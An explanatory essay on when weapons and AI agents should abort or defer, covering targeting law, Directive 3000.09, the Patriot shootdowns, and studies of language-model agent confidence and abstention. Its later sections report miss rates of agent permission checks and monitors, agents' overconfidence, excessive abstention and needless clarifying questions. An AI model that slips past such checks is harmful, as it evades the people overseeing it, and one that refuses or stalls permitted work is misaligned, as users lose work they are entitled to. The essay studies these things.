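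If any doubt ruled out an attack, almost no attack would be lawful. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the information reasonably available. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was stricter about verification in its 1987 commentary on the protocol, which said that even slight doubt obliges an attacker to seek more information.

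These two positions are compatible if slight doubt means looking again and substantial doubt means not attacking. The delivery drone's rule had a similar middle band, in which taking another look was the best choice. The US Defense Department moved closer to the treaty in 2023, when it instructed commanders in a revision of its *Law of War Manual* to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. None of these texts states a threshold as a percentage.

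### Whether the required certainty can be a number

Courts and governments have mostly set thresholds in words rather than numbers. In the 2003 *Galić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person unless the available information makes it reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. President Obama's 2013 policy for strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that no civilians would be harmed, which was stricter than the law. These standards leave room for judgement, but two officers can apply the same words to the same evidence and disagree.

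In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argue against requiring any fixed level of certainty before an attack. In their view, the law requires attackers to act as a reasonable attacker would in the circumstances, and that depends on the target's military value and the harm a mistake would cause. Geoffrey Corn (2012) also wants a standard that varies with the situation, but a more structured one. Corn borrows from US search law, under which police need stronger evidence for more intrusive steps.

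Adil Haque (2012) argues in *Killing in the Fog of War* that an attacker needs strong grounds for believing that a person is a combatant, however useful the attack would be, because the duty not to kill civilians is stronger than the duty to prevent harm by others. He objects to simply weighing the risk of killing a civilian against the risk of sparing a combatant, since that could justify attacking someone who is probably a civilian if the target were valuable enough.

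Autonomous weapons make this dispute more practical, because their software has to compare a confidence score with a threshold. Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher (2013), in "Out of the Loop", expected that people would set the level of doubt at which a weapon must hold fire, and could make the weapon more cautious where civilians are likely to be present. Peter Asaro (2012), a philosopher who campaigns against such weapons, argues that the law requires a human being to judge each use of lethal force. He thinks a better score wouldn't meet this requirement, because comparing two numbers isn't a judgement.

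A numerical threshold is most defensible as a minimum, so that a score below it always stops the attack and a score above it only allows the other legal checks to proceed. This would meet Haque's concern about valuable targets and still leave room for the circumstances that Schmitt and Schauss emphasise. But testers would have to show that the score is accurate where the army will use the weapon, and the army would have to avoid treating a score above the minimum as permission to attack. If a weapon attacked a thousand people who each had a calibrated 95% probability of being combatants, about 50 of them would be civilians.

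### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both types must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive doesn't define.

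Its abort rule requires both types to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". If jamming cuts the link to the operator, the weapon can only terminate the engagement.

This clause sets no numerical confidence level. A programme could translate a commander's intentions into a threshold, but the directive doesn't require it to. Elsewhere, the directive makes an under secretary responsible for establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Those apply to a weapon's overall performance, not to the confidence score it needs before a particular attack. A weapon that fails only once in a thousand tests could still have no rule for what to do when its confidence is low.

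The clause also gives little protection against high-confidence mistakes. A weapon that misidentified a bus as a missile launcher and destroyed it within the permitted time and area would detect no breach of its limits. Other parts of the directive address this risk through testing, reviews and a requirement that the design account for risks to non-targets.

The directive also takes false aborts into account. Its definition of "failure" states that reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets."

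US Defense Department policy requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, unless the weapons are exempt or the deputy secretary waives the reviews for urgent military need. The policy has never banned such weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the policy doesn't require a "human in the loop" either. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

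### The order to revise it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the latest public version is still the one from 2023.

The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version would have to contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. It forbids any arrangement that lets a company disable or degrade a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. If a supplier built its own abort rule into a model, the government would need to know about and approve it. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that the memorandum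 places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that weakening the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an error to get the host country to expel US forces. An adversary with that aim would gain more from causing a wrongful engagement than from causing a false abort.

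Another dispute is over which software the directive should cover. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not require a review of a stand-alone program that recommends targets, even if people approve nearly all its recommendations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions.

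Congress may settle part of this itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would write the existing reviews into law and require that people be able to intervene or terminate an action. It would also require records of how each system selects targets, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses would be especially useful for setting a threshold because they are far more common than fatal mistakes. However, the office that would check the weapons faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

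Written rules are also only a partial guide to practice. In October, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon weapons and projects using AI don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The watchdog surveyed projects that included target recognition.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

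Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but no one was killed.

The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22–23. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The investigating board thought they should have been narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

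The crew then checked for a signal identifying the aircraft as friendly and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than usual. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

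The missing reply was weaker evidence for firing than it seemed, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to send a friendly signal. This was particularly true with so many friendly aircraft in the air.

The second shootdown was on April 2, when a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the original directive, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units had been keeping their launchers on standby to prevent them from firing. When an apparent missile appeared on the screens, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as it could. The crew didn't realise that once the launchers were ready, the system would fire without any further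 human decision.

In a summary published in 2005, a Defense Science Board task force identified three main problems with Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, the batteries shared too little information with other forces, and the system's largely automatic operation did not suit the war. Engineers had designed Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles among about 41,000 coalition flights.

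The batteries shot down a friendly aircraft on only about one flight in 20,000. But of the eleven targets they engaged, nine were ballistic missiles and two, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. When missiles are so much rarer than aircraft, a classifier that seldom mistakes an aircraft for a missile can still produce a high selective risk.

The task force recommended better identification equipment, a shared picture of the airspace and more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support these changes. John Hawley, a psychologist who led follow-up research for the Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that changing the controls was not enough. Crews had learned to trust the automation and needed long, realistic training before they could supervise it effectively. He thought the Army had been slow to provide that training.

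### Incoming missiles and attacks near civilians

A false abort in missile defence can kill everyone the system was meant to protect, and there may be no second chance to fire. Suppose that failing to stop a real missile would kill 50 people on average, while shooting at a friendly aircraft would kill two. If deaths are the only losses and correctly holding fire causes none, the version of Chow's rule with separate losses for false and correct aborts gives a threshold of 2/(2 + 50), or about 4%. The defenders should therefore fire if the probability that the object is a missile is above 4%, even when it probably isn't one.

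The threshold for firing should be higher if the object might be an airliner. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. If a mistaken shot puts 290 lives at risk and holding fire puts 50 at risk, the threshold rises to 85%. A defence system therefore needs data on nearby air traffic, and its threshold should be higher near a busy air route than over an empty sea.

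The *Vincennes* case also shows that handing the decision to a person is not always safer. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending.

For a planned attack near civilians, by contrast, a mistaken engagement is usually worse than a false abort. If the target is a parked vehicle, a false abort may only delay the attack until the attackers have better information. If killing the occupants by mistake is ten times as bad as the delay, the confidence threshold for attacking is 10/11, or about 91%. Some delays do lead to deaths, for example when the vehicle is about to fire rockets at a town, so the harm from waiting needs to be estimated rather than assumed to be high. If a commander has substantial doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the law requires the commander to presume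 that they are, regardless of the ratio of harms or the value of the attack.

The directive reflects part of this difference. It exempts some defensive weapons from senior review if they protect places such as bases and ships from time-critical or saturation attacks, an operator supervises them, and they engage only objects, not people. These weapons must still be tested and obey the abort clause. The exemption is understandable because stopping to ask a distant headquarters could be fatal, but the need for speed is not evidence that the classifications are reliable. Patriot was doing this kind of work when it shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18.

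Deferral can fail in air defence even when the rules require it. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's accident investigators reported that the unit's radar was misaligned, and that its operator tried to report the target, got no answer and fired without permission. Procedure required the operator to hold fire in that situation. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, rejected the Iranian account as incomplete. If the account is right, a rule to hold fire when nobody answers needs a technical lock as well as an instruction.

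### Whether autonomy would reduce mistaken attacks

Larry Lewis, a researcher who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal human decision-maker. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), Lewis points to the mistakes people make in real operations and proposes judging human control across the whole targeting process instead of only at the moment of firing.

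The US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 supports this argument. The crew of a gunship mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. The military's investigation found that the crew had sent the building's coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing. Headquarters had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. A simple program could have compared the coordinates with the list and called for a halt without using a confidence score.

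In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski suggest software tools that could warn an attacker that civilians have entered an area, that the scene has changed since planners estimated the likely harm, or that the object in view is not the one the commander approved. These tools would help the attacker meet the duty to cancel or suspend the attack.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin also argues that a robot doesn't have to protect its own life. A soldier who hesitates at a checkpoint may die, whereas an army can accept losing a machine that waits for better evidence. Autonomy could therefore make false aborts less harmful and justify a stricter threshold. But an army that wanted to attack more targets could use the same technology with a looser threshold.

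Critics focus on that pressure for speed. Some officers in Abraham's account said they spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was male. At that pace, one officer could approve strikes on 180 people an hour, and even an attentive officer would learn little beyond what was already in the program's data. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI. The radiologists who followed wrong AI suggestions had far more time and were not in combat.

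Neither side has good evidence about the overall effect. Lewis's cases show that people make errors that software might have caught, but no published field trials show that such software reduces civilian deaths. The accounts of Lavender come from anonymous officers and describe how one army used one program. Another army might use a different program differently.

The two sides agree on more than the debate suggests. Lewis's most convincing examples involve software that stops attacks, while the critics' worst cases involve software that generates them. An army could therefore let software halt an attack on its own but require people to investigate properly before one begins. This would increase false aborts, which is tolerable when the attack can be delayed. Testers would also have to check that officers don't treat the absence of a warning as proof that no civilians are there.

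### The latest UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons on October 29, 2026, and that Peru's ambassador proposed completing a draft protocol by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument during the treaty's review conference in Geneva the following month (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

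The conference ended on November 21 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text grew weaker during the final night. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and reportedly to "prohibitions and restrictions", and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

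A group of government experts will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

Russia's position that existing law is enough has some basis, since the presumption of civilian status and the duty to cancel an attack apply to every weapon. But those rules don't specify how an army should test a confidence score, how long a weapon may search without contact, or what it must do when nobody answers. A new agreement could settle these questions without setting one confidence threshold for all weapons. Because the experts work by consensus, either Russia or the United States can block it.

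## Language-model agents that can stop or ask

A language-model agent rarely faces a decision as grave as firing a weapon, but it makes far more decisions. It chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a record, reads the result, and then chooses the next action, and it may do this hundreds of times in one task. A classifier, by contrast, gives one answer per case, which its designers can usually check against a known correct answer.

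An agent's steps depend on each other, so an early misunderstanding can spoil many later steps, even if each looks sensible. Some steps are also harder to reverse than others. Reading a file changes nothing, and a programmer can undo an edit if a copy exists, but nobody can unsend an email. Confidence is also harder to score. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, but these probabilities don't directly measure whether an action is right, since a well-formed command can still delete the wrong folder.

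### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of completing a 50-step task if its errors are independent and any error ruins the task.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

To complete nine in ten 50-step tasks, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

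Real agents can do better than the table suggests, partly because they notice and repair many mistakes, for instance when a test fails. Errors also cluster, since one misread instruction can cause ten errors in one task and none in others. But repair helps only with reversible steps, so an abort rule matters most just before an irreversible one.

### Four sources of a confidence score

Token probabilities need the least extra computation. They work reasonably well when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, but a long task involves thousands of tokens, most of which have little to do with whether the task will succeed. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, tested average token uncertainty on an agent that answers questions by querying a hospital database, and found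 a ranking quality of only 0.565, where 0.5 is random.

Designers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase, which works with any model. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) applied a threshold to stated confidence and cut a model's error rate from 23.6% to 9.4% while it still answered 63.7% of questions. When Ortiz removed two-thirds of the video frames, the median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and confidence based on token probabilities barely fell. Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't detect when evidence is missing. But the threshold worked better than that conclusion suggests, since the error rate stayed near 9% and the share of questions answered dropped to 53.7%.

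A third option is to measure agreement across samples by running the model several times and counting how often it reaches the same answer. This suits a diagnosis or a plan, but not an action such as a payment, which an agent can't repeat just to compare results. The answers can also agree because they repeat the same mistake. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three different models to predict whether coding tasks would succeed. All three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

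The last source is what happens during the task, including error messages, empty search results and references to files or tables that don't exist. These signals come from outside the model, so they don't depend on its assessment of its own work. Song and colleagues trained a small classifier on records of the database agent's steps, and it scored 0.787 at ranking that agent's answers. The classifier's main drawback is that it needs training data from many past tasks by the same agent.

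### Whether models act on their confidence

Telling an agent to stop when it is unsure works only if its confidence affects what it does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence has this effect in four phases, using 1,000 four-option factual questions. Most of their results come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

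In the first phase, the model had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the probability of its chosen option, calibrated on separate questions, and its stated confidence. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

The second phase added the option to abstain. Confidence recorded in the first phase predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other factor tested. GPT-4o behaved as if it had a soft threshold, abstaining half the time when its confidence was about 77%. It was not very good at choosing when to abstain. It declined 566 questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. Since its right answers fell from 637 to 300, roughly 60% of the abstentions were probably false aborts. The instructions may have contributed to these false aborts, because they included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had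 one.

The third phase tested whether confidence causally affects abstention by altering the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers calculated how the model's activity differed on average between confident and unconfident cases, then added or subtracted that difference as it responded to 500 questions. Abstention was highest, at 66.5%, when they pushed confidence down, and lowest, at 7.0%, when they pushed it up. They attributed about two-thirds of the effect to changes in confidence and a quarter to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

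In the fourth phase, the researchers instructed the model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. For GPT-4o, a typical variation in confidence affected abstention about as much as a typical variation in the threshold (standardised effects of 1.09 and 1.03). Confidence varied less than the threshold did, so its effect per point was larger, and one extra point of confidence offset 1.8 points of threshold.

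GPT-4o was also much more cautious than instructed. With a threshold of about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80%. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded it. A designer therefore can't write "stop below 80%" in a prompt and expect a threshold of 80%. It is safer to compare the confidence score with the threshold in ordinary code, or at least to measure where the model stops.

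The study did not test long tasks. Each answer was a single token, with no written reasoning, tools or later steps. The results can't show whether a mistake at step 5 would make an agent less confident at step 30, or whether the agent would then stop. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism governs decisions to backtrack or give up.

### Overconfidence on longer tasks

Kaddour and colleagues studied longer work, giving agents 100 software tasks, some of which lasted about 15 minutes. A second agent built on the same model reviewed each finished fix and estimated the chance that it worked.

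| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Across all the methods tested, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. An abort rule based on these estimates would therefore tend to miss failures. Recalibrating the estimates would not help much, because their ranking quality is so close to 0.5.

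Estimates made during the task were no more useful for Claude. Its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded. An agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped below 30% would have abandoned many attempts that were going to succeed, along with those that were going to fail.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of checking whether the fix was correct reduced the share of failed tasks that received high estimates from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered confidence in good and bad fixes equally. The other two models seemed to get slightly better at ranking good fixes above bad ones, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Newer models have replaced all three, so a company should repeat the test on the model it uses.

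### A database agent that can stop at three points

Song and colleagues built their monitor, Sentinel, around an agent that answers questions about intensive-care patients, such as how many received a certain drug. The agent writes database queries, reads the results and eventually gives an answer. Some questions have no answer in the database, and the agent should decline those.

Sentinel uses two small classifiers that read the record of the agent's work. One estimates how likely it is that the database can answer the question. If the likelihood is too low, Sentinel ends the task, sometimes before the first query. The other estimates whether the final answer will be right. Sentinel can use this second estimate to stop a task early when it is going badly, or to withhold a finished answer.

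A right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses L points, and declining an answerable question scores 0. If p is the chance that a finished answer is right, Chow's rule, adjusted for the reward for right answers, is to give the answer when

p ≥ L / (1 + L)

With L at 1, the agent should answer when it has at least a 0.50 chance of being right. With L at 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

Declining an unanswerable question also scores 1. Because 3% of the test questions were unanswerable, a system that refused everything would score 0.03. Song and colleagues tested penalties of 1, 4 and 9, with these average scores for GPT-4o:

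| Penalty L | Threshold | Agent alone | With Sentinel | Refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −1.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At the lowest penalty, Sentinel raised the accuracy of delivered answers from 54% to 69% but reduced the share of questions answered from 84% to 55%. For every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 39 to 17 and right answers from about 45 to 38, so Sentinel withheld roughly three wrong answers for each right one.

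At a penalty of 9, Sentinel's large improvement came from giving up on almost every question. Only three of the 2,101 test questions led to a finished answer with an estimated chance of being correct above 0.9, so Sentinel did no better than refusing everything. This result is still useful to a hospital, because it shows that this agent shouldn't answer questions on its own where mistakes are that serious.

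At a penalty of 1, early exits saved 13% of GPT-4o's steps without lowering its score. Across the five agents tested, they saved 13% to 28% of steps at that penalty and lowered the score by at most 0.01. GPT-4o's saving rose to 42% at higher penalties, but a larger saving doesn't by itself show better performance, because an agent that refused every question would save all of its steps.

The size of the gain depends on how the answers are marked. The researchers used another language model, which disagreed with human raters on 26% of a sample of the hardest cases. Under the benchmark's strict marking, only 52% of the answers that Sentinel delivered at the lowest penalty were right, and its lead over refusing everything fell from 0.21 to 0.03. The test also used only one database and mostly older, smaller models. Sentinel scored 0.92 at ranking the answers of two weak agents, because their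 failures were full of obvious errors, and 0.76 for those of GPT-4o. Song and colleagues warn that the signal may weaken as agents improve and fail less visibly.

### Thresholds for steps, tasks and types of action

A threshold on each step is simple but doesn't control the risk of failure over the whole task. An agent that is 99% confident at every step always passes a 99% threshold, yet it still fails about four in ten 50-step tasks. A designer could instead multiply the calibrated scores as the agent works and call for a review when the product falls below a limit. With steps at 99% and a limit of 80%, the review would come after 23 steps. If the work passed, the product would reset to 1.

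*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) develops a more flexible version. The agent updates its estimate of how likely it is to succeed as it works, and hands the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough. The method does well in simulation if the estimates are calibrated, but an agent with the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found would ask too late.

Thresholds can also depend on the type of action. Suppose that asking a programmer takes two minutes and that the programmer is always right. Measuring every loss in minutes, Chow's rule gives:

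| Action | Loss if wrong (minutes) | Threshold for acting without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that has a backup | 5 | 0.60 |
| Emailing a customer | 200 | 0.99 |
| Deleting a live database | 10,000 | 0.9998 |

An agent can do a lot of reversible work at modest confidence and save its questions for just before an irreversible step. The confidence required to delete a live database is too high to confirm by testing, so this belongs among the actions that designers bar or always refer to a person.

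### Error rates of permission checks

Coding agents originally asked users to approve most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. This rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe, but a later experiment provides better evidence of it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

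Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But the gap is very large and fits the inattentive approval found in other fields. By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started with the automatic check on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

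The check allows some low-risk actions automatically and examines the rest in two stages. A fast, cautious filter screens each of these actions first, and a slower stage re-examines any that the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 780 false blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through. After a false block, the agent usually has to find another way to do the job. The check hands control to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

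Even at a 0.4% rate, an agent that takes 200 safe actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block. The 17% figure is much less certain because it comes from only 52 real cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed within limits that needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven, and the agent found a safer route in four of the seven. The agent stopped to wait for a person on only three actions, whereas the older rule would have caused 720 interruptions. Overall, they report about 200 times fewer stops.

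Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested Claude Code's check using requests that were deliberately vague about how far the agent could go. The check missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, partly because some never reached the stage that examines them. The table includes only those that reached that stage.

| Test | Safe actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
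|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage (Anthropic) | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code, both stages (Anthropic) | 0.4% | 17% |
| Claude Code, vague requests (Ji and colleagues) | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| Codex (Trębacz and colleagues) | 0.9% | 9.7% |

These rates can't be used to rank the products. OpenAI measured misses on artificial cases, and it counted an action as safe if a user had approved it, which is a weak standard when users approve almost everything. Anthropic has also strengthened its check since Ji and colleagues tested it. But both error rates rose on vague requests, which suggests the check had trouble telling safe actions from dangerous ones.

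A check can rank actions better if it has better evidence. The same command can delete temporary files in one project and the only copy of the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes running each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A reviewing model gets a short report of what changed, and the system then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. With this method, 6.7% of 682 tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% under six existing systems. On another set of tasks, which paired harmful commands with harmless ones that looked identical, it blocked only one of the 102 harmless commands. The trial run works because the action can be reversed until it has been reviewed. An email or a payment can't be reversed this way because its effects reach outside the copy.

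### Questions nobody needed to answer

Agents also make both errors when deciding whether to ask for information. They interrupt users with unnecessary questions and guess when they should have asked. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) examined 609 questions that current agents put to simulated users. Only 24% sought a requirement that the user had left out, while 53% asked about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Yet most agents rarely asked for clarification on tasks that involved finding information. GPT-6 Astra did so in 23.0% of those runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model exceeded 5%.

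Agents that ask more questions don't necessarily succeed more often. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions and completed 3% of its sessions successfully. Claude asked far less often and completed 11%. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that asking questions lowered the success rate.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on both errors. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap in the instructions, recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve, and the score combines them:

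score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has three gaps. An agent that asks 50 questions, three of which resolve the gaps, has 6% precision and full recall, for an F1 score of 0.11. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the rest scores 0.50. The score penalises agents for asking too many questions, but it gives precision and recall equal weight whatever the task. Before an agent deletes a database, failing to ask one necessary question could be far worse than asking 47 unnecessary ones.

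More than half of the questions in *PersonaCUABench* concerned something the user had already stated. Agents could avoid many of these unnecessary questions without changing the threshold by searching their instructions for the answer before asking.
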